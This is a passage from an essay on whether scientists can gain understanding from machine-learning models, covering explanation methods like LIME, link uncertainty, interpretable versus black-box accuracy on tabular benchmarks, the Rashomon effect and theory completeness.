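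Oh acknowledges that the argument relies mainly on one case and that it gives no measure of how much inaccuracy is acceptable. The lack of a measure is a serious gap, because a warning that an explanation is approximate doesn't help a scientist who can't tell which parts of it to believe.

### Whether explanations are like idealised models

Critics of explanation methods often call their output rationalisation, a plausible story that may have little to do with how the black box reached its answer. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) restates the charge as an argument that the explanation computes a different function from the black box, that it doesn't match the black box's output perfectly, and that an explanation with both faults probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher grants the two faults but rejects the last step, because many respected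 scientific models differ from the things they describe in the same two ways.

One of his examples is the ideal gas law:

$$PV = nRT$$

The ideal gas law relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a gas to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, with a constant $R$. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but people who learn the law still understand something about gases. Another example is a model of why vampire bats share blood with bats that have failed to feed. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and interacts in pairs. These assumptions are wildly false, but they remove complications that would otherwise hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

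Fleisher thinks LIME works in a similar way. To explain why a network refused someone a loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a higher income in one and a smaller debt in another, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. The sum is much simpler than the network. It sets unimportant inputs to zero, as the gas law does with the attraction between molecules. It also concentrates on small changes, the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

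The comparison is weakest on the question of limits. Chemists have a more accurate equation for gases, due to van der Waals:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

The constant $a$ allows for attraction between molecules and $b$ for the space they occupy. The ideal gas law sets both to zero. A chemist knows that this is false and roughly how much error it causes, which is negligible when a small amount of gas fills a large volume but serious when the gas is strongly compressed. Someone who reads a LIME explanation usually can't tell whether a zero is false. If the weight on the applicant's age is zero, age may have made no difference, or it may have mattered in a way that a weighted sum can't express, for example by helping the application when income is slightly higher and harming it when income is slightly lower.

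In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an earlier defence of inexact explanations, Páez describes a moderate view on which understanding can survive some falsehoods as long as the central claims are true. The central claim of a LIME explanation is surely which inputs mattered most. Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP can identify different inputs as most important for the same prediction, so the errors are sometimes in the central claim.

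I think this problem is often fixable, though.

LIME reports when it can't find a weighted sum that fits reasonably well, and anyone with access to the black box can test the explanation on inputs increasingly far from the original case until it fails. Few scientists can experiment on their subject so easily. Once someone has found an explanation's limits this way, it is much more like the gas law than an explanation taken straight from the software. Fleisher claims only that explanation methods face no objection in principle, and allows that successful uses may be rare so far.

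Even so, the gas law is an idealised account of gases, whereas a LIME model is an idealised account of a network, which may not resemble what the scientist is studying.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the more modest case that explanations are tools for exploration. They can help scientists find out what a model is a model of. The chest x-ray network that relied on the word "portable", for instance, was partly a model of hospital equipment. Explanations can also help scientists infer causes in complicated systems, and suggest hypotheses about the procedures that minds and brains use. A later version of the paper, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that explanations can help medical researchers define more precisely what they are trying to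 explain.

Explanations can be quite unreliable and still be useful for choosing experiments. Suppose 20 genes out of 1,000 affect a disease, and a laboratory can test only 20. If it chose them at random, it would find 0.4 relevant genes on average. If a feature attribution put 5 relevant genes among its top 20, three quarters of the tests would fail, but the laboratory would still find more than ten times as many relevant genes as it would by chance. A wrong suggestion wastes only an experiment, as long as nobody treats the list as a finding.

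Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, therefore argue that scientists should make explanations of this kind testable, the same standard they apply to any other scientific explanation. They also point out that scientists can learn what information a model uses without learning how it works. Particle physicists found that adding physically meaningful quantities to a network's training data hardly improved its predictions, but that removing the information about such quantities ruined the predictions. The network had evidently picked up that information on its own, though neither experiment showed how.

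Their account of scurvy shows the value of looking for an explanation after finding a good predictor. The British navy gave its sailors a daily ration of lemons from 1797, after James Lind showed that lemons worked. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Only the discovery of vitamin C explained the failures. A feature attribution that identified lemons would have been correct and useful, but it would not have shown that boiling the juice made it less effective.

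The exploratory case alone doesn't favour black boxes, since scientists can get hypotheses from readable models too. A black box has the advantage when it picks up something the readable model misses, as the forest did with variable 12. In the Alzheimer's data, four proteins appeared in all six models, so a team looking for proteins to investigate could have started with those without explaining a black box.

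## The case that outside evidence matters more than transparency

People who build readable models and people who explain black boxes both want a clearer view of the model. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that scientists usually lack evidence connecting the model to the thing they want to understand. In her view, this lack of evidence, rather than the model's complexity itself, limits how much scientists can learn about the world from it.

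Her first example is far simpler than a neural network. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many cities are racially segregated. He put two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the closest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. He repeated this until no coin needed to move, and the board ended up segregated. Mild preferences were enough to separate the two types, since every coin would have stayed in a neighbourhood where only 30% of the others were like it.

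Anyone can follow Schelling's segregation model from start to finish, but how much it explains depends on the question. It gives a how-possibly explanation, an account of what could produce segregation, because it shows that personal preferences could do so without racist institutions. A how-actually explanation, an account of what does produce segregation in real cities, needs evidence that residents have such preferences and act on them. Nobody had that evidence when Schelling published the model, and researchers found only a limited amount about twenty years later. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty". If researchers had found that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would have been just as easy to follow but would not have explained segregation in any real city.

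So transparency is not enough, and Sullivan argues that scientists can also do without much of it. Suppose a climate model has to compute factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. A programmer can write this calculation in at least two ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one the computer uses. Sullivan accepts that scientists could learn very little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. But people who train a neural network also know how they trained and tested it, and saliency maps give them a rough idea of which parts of an image affect the answer. She thinks this is enough to learn about the world, provided there is evidence linking the model to it.

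### Three networks that are equally hard to read

Sullivan compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of skin, and its developers reported that it identified melanoma better than dermatologists. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they decide which moles to biopsy largely by looking at them. A network that works from appearance therefore has a strong link to the disease, and any new visual patterns it picks up are worth investigating. The link is weaker for patients with darker skin, because the developers trained the network mainly on photographs of white skin.

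Another network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 conditions. It was good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find difficult, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers suspected that doctors screen so many people for diabetes at routine check-ups that having had the test no longer helps identify who will develop it. If so, some of the network's successes may depend on a doctor having already suspected something and ordered a test. Deep Patient's results show that past records contain information about future illness, but they don't explain why people fall ill.

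The link between model and phenomenon is weakest for a network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it could tell which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that traces both sexual orientation and some facial features to hormones before birth. But they noted that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Other research counted against the theory too. Sullivan concludes that the network's accuracy does not help anyone understand why people differ in orientation.

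These cases give good reason to think that outside evidence matters. We can learn less from them about transparency, because the evidence varies from case to case while the models are equally opaque. A better test would compare two models supported by equally good evidence, only one of which people could read.

### How much understanding a black box can give

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that Sullivan's claim depends on what she means by understanding. They agree that the link matters but reject the comparison with factorials. Anyone who knows what a factorial is can state in one line how to get the right output for every input. Nobody can do this for handwritten digits. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, there are about $10^{236}$ possible images, and no short rule picks out the ones that show a 7. The climate scientist knows what her factorial routine computes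 but not how, whereas scientists don't fully know what a neural network computes or how.

Räz and Beisbart also think that Sullivan's examples fall short of explanation. Deep Patient may show how one model can predict many diseases, but it doesn't identify a possible cause of any of them. Networks can still reveal associations and suggest what to investigate next. This contributes to objectual understanding, a weaker kind that may not include an explanation, and Räz and Beisbart find Sullivan's claim plausible for this kind. They think the claim fails for explanatory understanding, because a network can predict well for reasons unrelated to what produces the outcome, and scientists have to know more about the network to rule this out.

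They add that knowledge of a model is hard to separate from evidence for its link, and the case of the dating photographs supports this. The link looked weak partly because the developers had found that the network responded to grooming. Someone who knew only the network's accuracy would have had less reason to doubt the hormone theory.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), works out what explanatory understanding would require. One team trained 32 networks to forecast the weather using almost no meteorological knowledge, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Suppose a scientist uses such a network to predict a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm occurs, she has to meet five conditions:

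- She has an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the storm, contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its central points.
- She accepts it.
- She can reason with it, for example about what would happen if conditions were slightly different.
- She has good grounds for accepting it.

Beisbart writes out the network's forecast as an argument with two premises: temperature, pressure and so on have certain values now, and later values depend on them in the way the network computes. The second premise may contain a law of nature, but nobody can tell without learning more about the network. A conventional weather simulation also involves too many calculations to follow, but its programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it, so scientists know that its forecasts rest on laws. Scientists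 therefore need a description of what the model does in terms of the atmosphere more than they need a view of every step.

The scientist can't reason from an explanation she can't state, though it may be reasonable to trust that such an accurate network contains the right one somewhere. Beisbart compares this to trusting that a friend knows where the party is when you don't know yourself. The scientist can rerun the network with different inputs, but then she depends on the computer for every answer. Scientists do sometimes find a law in a network, as one team did with planetary orbits. Beisbart describes that case as "explanation in, explanation out" because the team had already built other parts of Newton's mechanics into the network.

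A strong link therefore isn't enough for an explanation either, since scientists can have excellent evidence that a network captures real correlations and still not know whether it contains an explanation. But Beisbart also describes a use of machine learning that supports Sullivan. Researchers ran a model of the climate with and without the warming influence of human activity, and it reproduced the observed rise in temperature only when they included that influence. Researchers can identify a partial cause this way without knowing the model's inner workings in detail. But they have to be sure the input they change isn't a proxy for another cause they left out, and they can judge this only if they already know a good deal about the climate.

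### Toy models and phenomenological models

Sullivan develops the comparison with Schelling in *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2024). She argues that learned models function like toy models, the simple and heavily idealised models that scientists use to think about something real. A neural network is not simple, but like a toy model, it distorts its subject. The melanoma network, for instance, works from resized images that are less like real skin than the originals. Sullivan thinks the distortion does no harm as long as scientists know how to translate facts about the model into claims about the world. Similarly, a viewer can still learn what someone looks like from a photograph with inverted colours, if the viewer knows about the inversion.

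For a neural network, the translation has two steps. An explanation method first turns the network's weights into features that people recognise, such as differences in pigment. Scientists then have to connect those features to the disease, which requires evidence from outside the model. Sullivan thinks the network offers only a how-possibly explanation until they have that evidence.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that this credits learned models with more explanation than they usually give. Jensen prefers to call them phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its mechanism, like the empirical curves astronomers fit to dark matter. On this view, a learned model is already connected to the world because it comes from observations, but scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies it has picked up. Jensen calls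 this mechanism uncertainty. *Machine learning and theory ladenness* (2026) makes the same comparison and argues that how people build these models depends very little on the theories of the field they are working in.

Jensen is right that Schelling was in a different position. He started with a mechanism and no supporting data, whereas people who train a network start with data and no mechanism. But the link between a model trained on data and the phenomenon can still be doubtful. Deep Patient's records reflect which tests doctors chose to order as well as who was ill, and people choose their dating photographs to attract a partner. Before looking for a mechanism, scientists have to find out whether the association reflects the phenomenon or only how someone collected the data. Mechanism uncertainty therefore seems to add to link uncertainty rather than replace it.

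### Why perfect accuracy and perfect faithfulness leave a gap

Outside evidence is also needed because, as Oh and Jin point out, scientists could make a model perfectly reliable and its explanation perfectly faithful to the model without ever comparing how the model works with how the world works.

The problem is easiest to see when a model relies on something plainly irrelevant. Researchers used saliency maps to examine networks that detected COVID-19 from chest x-rays and did well on images held back from training. The maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an x-ray. Swapping markers between positive and negative images confirmed this, because it changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers helped give the source away. At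 new hospitals, where this no longer worked, the networks lost about half their performance. The saliency maps were faithful, but they highlighted markers and lungs in the same way, so only people who knew something about x-rays could tell that the markers were irrelevant.

Tests at new hospitals can't expose a misleading feature that is present at every hospital. Oh and Jin suggest that patients' positioning for x-rays could be an example. Suppose every hospital x-rays sick patients in one position and healthy patients in another. A network that responds to position and a network that responds to diseased lungs would make the same prediction for every patient and get the same score at every hospital. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would have to edit an image to show a sick patient in the position used for healthy ones, or find a ward that positions everybody identically. Both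 methods require knowledge of the disease or of hospital practice that the network and its explanation don't provide.

Even a model that relies on nothing irrelevant and is right for every possible input may not work the way nature does. Imagine that someone stacks logs in rows, with ten in the bottom row, nine in the next, and so on up to a single log. One program counts the logs by adding up the rows. Another uses a formula for any number of rows, $n$:

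$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

Both programs give 55 for ten rows, and they agree for every other number of rows. A faithful explanation of the second program would include a multiplication and a halving, but neither was a step in stacking the logs. A scientist who happened to have the first program and assumed that its steps matched those of the stacking would be correct. Oh and Jin argue that she still wouldn't know it, because with the second program she would have had equally good evidence for the same assumption and been wrong.

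Beisbart does not object in principle to inferring that a network must have picked up the relevant laws or causes if it succeeds across an extremely broad range of cases, but he thinks the networks in use have too narrow a range to support this. The inference also needs a premise from outside the model, namely that wrong mechanisms rarely work so widely. Oh and Jin acknowledge that scientists seldom rely on the two checks alone, and usually consult earlier research and run follow-up experiments before claiming that a feature is part of a mechanism.

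The argument is a change of emphasis for Oh, who earlier defended post-hoc explanations as a source of scientific knowledge. Much of that defence still holds, because Oh always required scientists to test what an explanation suggested, as the diabetes researchers did by measuring how close islets were to fat cells.

Oh's comparison between readable models and approximate explanations is harder to defend because Oh and Jin now stress that an explanation is a model of a model, not a candidate account of the phenomenon. Oh had also counted the diabetes network's reliance on cells other than beta cells as a contribution to understanding the disease. By the later standard, this finding only gives biologists a how-possibly explanation to investigate.

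### What readable models gain and what they still need

An interpretable model has no separate explanation that could be unfaithful, but its steps can still differ from those of the process it predicts. The formula for the logs is about as readable as a formula can be, and its steps don't match those of the stacking. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that when scientists have only observational data, with many measurements that stand in for the things they care about, many incompatible mechanisms can produce nearly the same relationships in the data. Accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are then not enough to show that anyone has found the right mechanism. McCormick is mainly worried about complex models, especially large language models that propose mechanisms, but the same reasoning applies to simple models.

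Beisbart's conditions help to show what readability adds. A doctor can reason with the seven-protein sum for Alzheimer's disease in a way that nobody can with 96 rounds of trees. But the sum contains weights and no known causes, so it isn't obviously an explanation of the disease, and reading it gives her no grounds for thinking the disease works that way. It does let her see which claims she would have to test.

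One possible remedy is to build known causes into the model from the start. Oh and Jin reply that the structure found in the model is then structure the modeller assumed. For example, if a toxicologist requires the predicted death rate never to fall as the dose of a chemical rises, the finished curve will not fall, and she can't cite its shape as evidence that the chemical is harmful. The requirement can still help by excluding some models that fit the data by accident. If the restricted model also predicts as well as an unrestricted one, that is modest evidence for her assumption. But a restriction covers only what the modeller specified, so a network that has to go through the right stages in the right order may still carry out each stage quite differently from nature.

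Oh and Jin mention several kinds of outside support, and all of them can help readable models as well as black boxes:

- **Established theory.** Knowledge of how skin cancers look gave the melanoma network its strong link, and existing research on sexual orientation counted against the claims about faces. Theory is least helpful when a model has picked up something new, since there may be no theory about it yet.
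- **Agreement with systems of known structure.** Suppose a model of one species relies heavily on a certain gene to predict a trait, and biologists have already traced how that gene produces the same trait in a related species. They then have some reason to think that the gene does the same job in both. How good a reason it is depends on how similar the species are.
- **Intervention.** Two models that agree on every existing record may disagree about what happens when someone changes one factor and keeps the others fixed, so an experiment can eliminate one of them. The change has to be to the phenomenon itself. Swapping the markers on x-rays showed what the networks relied on, but it could not have shown anything about COVID-19.

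Oh and Jin do not say how much of this support is enough. That probably depends on the claim, because even a successful experiment may show that something works without showing how, as James Lind's did with lemons for scurvy.

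## Whether simple models lose accuracy, and what to do when many models fit

Scientists can't learn from a model about patterns it doesn't capture. For example, a model that adds together separate curves for rain and temperature can't show that rain helps crops only in hot weather. Accurate predictions don't prove that a model works the way nature does. But if readable models predicted much worse than black boxes, scientists who used only readable models would miss some of the patterns in their data.

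Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. Suppose a drug has the opposite effect in the 1% of patients who carry a rare gene variant. A model that ignores the variant loses at most about one percentage point of accuracy. In many comparisons that would count as a tie, although the variant may be the most interesting thing in the data.

### How readable models compare on tables of data

Simple models did well in early comparisons. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed about two decades ago that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a popular collection of datasets. Bruce Hoadley, the credit-scoring expert who replied to Breiman, found that models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on test data, and that a readable scorecard slightly beat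 a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it is normal for noisy tables of data. She thinks Breiman missed this because he was thinking of straight-line formulas and of decision trees built with a step-by-step shortcut, which was all that computers could handle in 1984.

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, though their advantage shrank over the years. The search ended in November 2024, and most of the networks had an old and simple design, so the review provides little evidence about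 the strongest competitors today.

Those competitors are networks pretrained on a great many tables, often artificial ones. A user gives such a network a new table in which some outcomes are known, and it predicts the rest.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that now includes many of these networks. The team reviewed 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. The leaderboard's best-known readable entry is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees and can include terms for pairs of inputs. LightGBM is a program for boosted trees, similar to XGBoost.

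*TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of the pretrained networks, gives the standings of 99 entries in October 2026. For each model, the table below shows how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was, on average.

| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 datasets with a category to predict | 13 datasets with a number to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |
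| EBM (additive) | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |

EBM was much closer to LightGBM than to the leading network, and far ahead of the linear model. The leaderboard also rates methods as chess federations rate players, by who beats whom. The October ratings imply that LightGBM would beat EBM on about 7 datasets in 10, and that Kumo-Tabular would beat EBM on about 98 in 100. The order at the top changes quickly. In a November report, a version of LimiX-2, another pretrained network, is ahead of Kumo-Tabular (*Seldon TFM family*, 2026).

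These averages cover very different cases. When Erickson and colleagues first ran the benchmark, EBM scored 0.840 at predicting diabetes and LightGBM 0.837, on the same ranking measure as the Alzheimer's models, so choosing the readable model lost no accuracy. On another dataset, which records how loud a section of aircraft wing is in a wind tunnel, EBM's typical error was 1.9 decibels, against 1.3 for the best boosted trees and 1.1 for an early pretrained network. An engineer who studied only the EBM would miss a good deal of what the other models captured about the noise.

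But a large percentage in the table can reflect a small loss. On an airline passenger satisfaction dataset, EBM scored 0.986 and LightGBM 0.995. LightGBM's error was almost two thirds lower, but both models ranked nearly every pair of passengers correctly.

Medical tables often resemble the diabetes data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares XGBoost with a pretrained network, TabPFN-3, on clinical datasets. The network scored slightly higher on diabetes (0.842 to 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 to 0.885), but lower on two collections of intensive-care records (0.792 to 0.819, and 0.759 to 0.792). This suggests that the newest networks detect little in such data that older methods missed, though it doesn't test readable models directly, since both models are black boxes.

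An accurate additive model can also be hard to read. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets, 24 of them real. EBM was about as accurate as boosted trees, but on the real datasets it had 2,278 components on average, because it stores its curves as long lookup tables. Two compact models with roughly a hundred components scored 0.006 to 0.014 lower across all the datasets. The component count exaggerates how hard EBM is to read, since a reader looks at a plotted curve and not at its hundreds of steps. Still, the readable models that come closest to black boxes in accuracy are much more complex than the seven-protein sum.

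*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents CALM, a method for improving accuracy while keeping simple curves. CALM can give one input several curves and uses a small decision tree to choose between them. In the crop example, it could draw one rainfall curve for hot fields and another for cool ones. CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap between additive models and XGBoost when predicting numbers, and 31% when predicting categories. On a dataset about bicycle hire, deeper trees raised the share of the gap it closed from 62% to 85%, but also gave the reader about twice as many conditional effects to follow.

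Accuracy also depends on which readable model a scientist tries. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting numbers, EBM and symbolic regression did best, and linear models were near the bottom. They excluded datasets generated from physics equations, which would have given symbolic regression an unfair advantage. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking of methods changed from one dataset to the next. So when a linear model predicts a quantity badly, that is very little evidence about readable models in general.

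### Images, proteins and weather

Readable models do well on tables because each column, unlike a single pixel in an image, usually means something by itself. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image recognition and language. Another such network, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the folded shape of many proteins from their sequence about as accurately as a laboratory can measure it, and no known formula short enough to read comes close.

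Rudin's explanation is that some problems contain almost no noise, and she expects complex models to help only with those. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two people with identical medical records may have different outcomes.

Hurricanes don't fit this division well. Nobody can be sure where a storm will be in five days, yet in the 2025 Atlantic season another DeepMind model predicted the paths of storms better than the main physical simulations. None of the serious competitors, including the simulations, was simple enough for a person to follow.

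### Why noise can make room for a simple model

Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model $f$ in some family $F$ whose error $L$ is within a chosen margin $\theta$ of the error of the best model, $\hat f$:

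$$R(\theta) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \theta \,\}$$

If the best decision tree is wrong for 10% of patients and the margin is 2 percentage points, every tree that is wrong for at most 12% belongs to the set.

In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose each point on a map is a model from a complicated family, with similar models close together. The simple models are towns, and no point is more than 10 kilometres from one. If the Rashomon set, which is the region of accurate models, is big enough to hold a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, it must contain a town, so at least one simple model is accurate. If it can hold four such circles without overlap, at least four simple models are accurate.

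Noise tends to enlarge the region of accurate models. Suppose two rules disagree about 5% of patients, and without noise the first would always be right. The second would then be right 95% of the time. Now suppose chance reverses the outcome for 30% of patients. The first rule is right 70% of the time and the second is right

$$0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 68\%$$

The gap has shrunk from five points to two, so a rule that was clearly worse may now count as nearly as good as the best one.

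*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds the analyst's behaviour to the argument. Noise makes complicated models overfit and do worse on new data, and the analyst who notices this switches to a simpler family of models. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler family, because the number of bad models grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones as a family becomes more complex. With so many good models, the analyst may find one that is simpler still. For one form of linear regression, the paper also proves directly that adding noise to the inputs increases the share of good models.

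The argument assumes that the data are noisy enough and that simple models can imitate complicated ones well. The second assumption can fail even when the data are very noisy. Suppose a machine usually works if an even number of its ten switches are on, and the switches are set at random. No small tree and no sum of separate curves can predict whether it works better than guessing, because knowing the position of one switch doesn't help until the other nine are known. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin, Semenova and others, acknowledges that cases with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct, although most real tables of data seem to have large ones.

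The argument also implies only that a simple model comes within the margin. A model that ignores the rare gene variant would still come within a margin of two points.

Rudin makes the stronger claim that very complex neural networks haven't made noticeable progress on many noisy problems because they can't. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since pretrained networks lead the 2026 standings on a benchmark that includes plenty of noisy data. The theory more convincingly explains why EBM lost no accuracy on the diabetes data but a lot on the aircraft wing data, which came from a wind tunnel and has much less noise.

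### The black box as a yardstick

Scientists can learn something from an accurate black box without explaining it. If it predicts better than their theory from the same inputs, the theory has missed something predictable. Economists call the share of predictable variation that a theory captures its completeness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) gives the formula, which in simpler notation is

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{theory}}}{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{best}}}$$

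Here $e_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a crude guess, $e_{\text{theory}}$ is the lowest error the theory can reach, and $e_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error any method could reach. Nobody knows $e_{\text{best}}$, so researchers estimate it with a black box.

For example, people who try to write down a random series of coin flips tend to produce patterns, such as too few long runs of heads. Suppose a naive guess at the next flip is wrong 50% of the time, a psychological theory is wrong 48.5% of the time, and a black box is wrong 40% of the time. The theory reduces the error by 1.5 percentage points and the black box reduces it by 10, so the theory's completeness is 15%. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan found in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) that existing theories explained roughly 15% of the predictable variation in such sequences.

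The theory's error is hard to interpret without the black box's error for comparison. If the black box had been wrong 48% of the time, the same theory would have had a completeness of 75%, and most of its remaining errors would have looked like chance. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) finds that completeness varies a great deal across theories of random sequences, choices between lotteries and people's first moves in games. If completeness is low, a better theory could predict more accurately from the same inputs, but if it is high and the predictions are still poor, researchers probably need new inputs.

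*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) also describes mixed results, with some economic models nearly complete and others predicting far less accurately than machine learning. A theory that seems complete may turn out not to be, since a better algorithm or more data could lower the estimate of $e_{\text{best}}$. A theory flexible enough to fit anything would also be complete, but it would explain nothing. Economists therefore also measure a theory's restrictiveness, or how much it rules out, by testing how badly it fits artificial datasets.

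Psychologists have used the same idea to find what a theory is missing. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a team started with a basic model of how people make moral choices and added features until it was about as accurate as a neural network. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) turns this into a general method and applies it to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. Researchers train a network on the choices, look for cases that the network predicts well but the theory does not, work out what those cases have in common, and revise the theory.

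Suppose the theory only counts the lives on each side, while the network has learned that people try to save children. Many of the cases that the theory gets wrong and the network gets right will then involve children. If the researchers looked at all the theory's errors, they would also find many arbitrary choices that no theory could predict. In the Moral Machine data, the simple models did well, and the network revealed their shortcomings only once the dataset was large enough.

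Training a network for each new experiment takes a lot of data. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) avoids this by using Centaur, an existing model of human behaviour. A language model receives a theory's code and the cases the theory missed, then suggests changes. The result is still a theory people can read.

A black box's accuracy, used as a yardstick for a theory, measures what is predictable in the data, which may include patterns that aren't part of the phenomenon. A medical theory would have looked incomplete next to the networks that used markers on chest x-rays to detect COVID-19, because it ignored the markers. Researchers still have to check that what the black box found is worth adding to the theory.

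### What a large Rashomon set costs

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find an accurate readable model but harder to know whether it is the right one. Suppose a disease is caused by A, and 90% of patients have either both A and the disease or neither. A blood marker, B, has no effect on the disease but matches A in 98% of patients, and mismatches between B and A are independent of mismatches between A and the disease. A scientist considers two rules, "diseased if A" and "diseased if B".

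The first rule is right 90% of the time. The second is right if B agrees with A and A matches the disease, or if both mismatches happen at once and cancel out:

$$0.98 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.10 = 88.4\%$$

In a test on 200 patients, the rules disagree about only 4 of them. The rule based on A will probably be right about three or four of these, but that is weak evidence. If neither rule were better, one of them would still be right about all four in one test out of eight. Without noise, a single disagreement would be enough to identify the correct rule, because that rule would never be wrong. So the noise that allows simple models to do well also makes it harder to choose between them.

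Both rules are completely transparent, but only the first includes the cause. A scientist who had fitted only the second could understand it and explain it to colleagues, and they might then spend years developing a drug to lower B.

### Measuring importance across many models

One remedy is to measure how much an input matters in every good model, not just one. Suppose half of the patients have A. If the scientist shuffles the values of A among them, as Breiman did with the hepatitis data, the accuracy of "diseased if A" drops from 90% to about 50%, while the accuracy of "diseased if B" doesn't change. Across these two models, the importance of A therefore ranges from 0 to 40 points, and that of B from 0 to about 38. The scientist can tell from these wide ranges that the data don't yet show which input matters.

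An input that is important in every good model is a much safer choice for further research. The four proteins that appeared in all six of the Alzheimer's models passed a rough version of this test. But a low minimum importance doesn't prove that an input is useless. Both A and B have a minimum of zero, yet a model that used neither would do no better than chance.

According to Rudin, programs can now list every accurate sparse decision tree for a dataset, which would have been practically impossible in 1984. Her group's Rashomon Importance Distribution also accounts for chance variation in the sample. It randomly resamples the data many times, finds the good models for each new sample, and combines the results into a probability distribution for each input's importance.

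More patients would help separate A from B only if the scientist also narrowed the margin. The rule based on B is 1.6 points less accurate, so with a margin of 2 points it would normally stay in the Rashomon set however many patients took part. Rudin thinks methods like this can provide fairly reliable causal information without relying on any single model, but that seems too optimistic when the real cause is missing from the data. If nobody had recorded A, every good model would rely on B, and B would look important in all of them.

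### Models whose parameters the data determine

Some ambiguities would remain even with unlimited data, such as how a weighted sum should divide weight between two inputs that are always equal. In a neural network, swapping two units in the same layer along with their connections changes the list of weights but none of the predictions. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different predictions, so that with enough data only one set of values would fit.

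Ma, Liang and Li (2026), in *Behavior Learning (BL)*, argue that scientists can't reliably estimate a model's true parameters without identifiability, and may not even be able to show that the model is wrong. They propose a family of models that treats behaviour as an attempt to get the best available result. In its basic form, each possible choice gets a score:

$$\lambda_0 \tanh(u) - \lambda_1 \max(0, c) - \lambda_2 |t|$$

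In a house purchase, $u$ measures how much the buyer likes the house. The tanh function levels off, so each further improvement counts for less. The second term penalizes breaking a limit such as a budget, and $c$ measures by how much. The third penalizes departing in either direction from a condition that should hold exactly, such as agreement with the buyer's beliefs about the market. The higher a choice's score, the more probable it is under the model. People can read $u$, $c$ and $t$ as short formulas, which Ma and colleagues fitted to Boston housing data to describe a typical buyer.

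For a version with smoother penalties, they prove that the parameters are unique under certain conditions. This removes one source of ambiguity, but only within the chosen family of models. If buyers don't evaluate houses as these models assume, a single set of parameters could still fit the data best while describing a process that doesn't exist.

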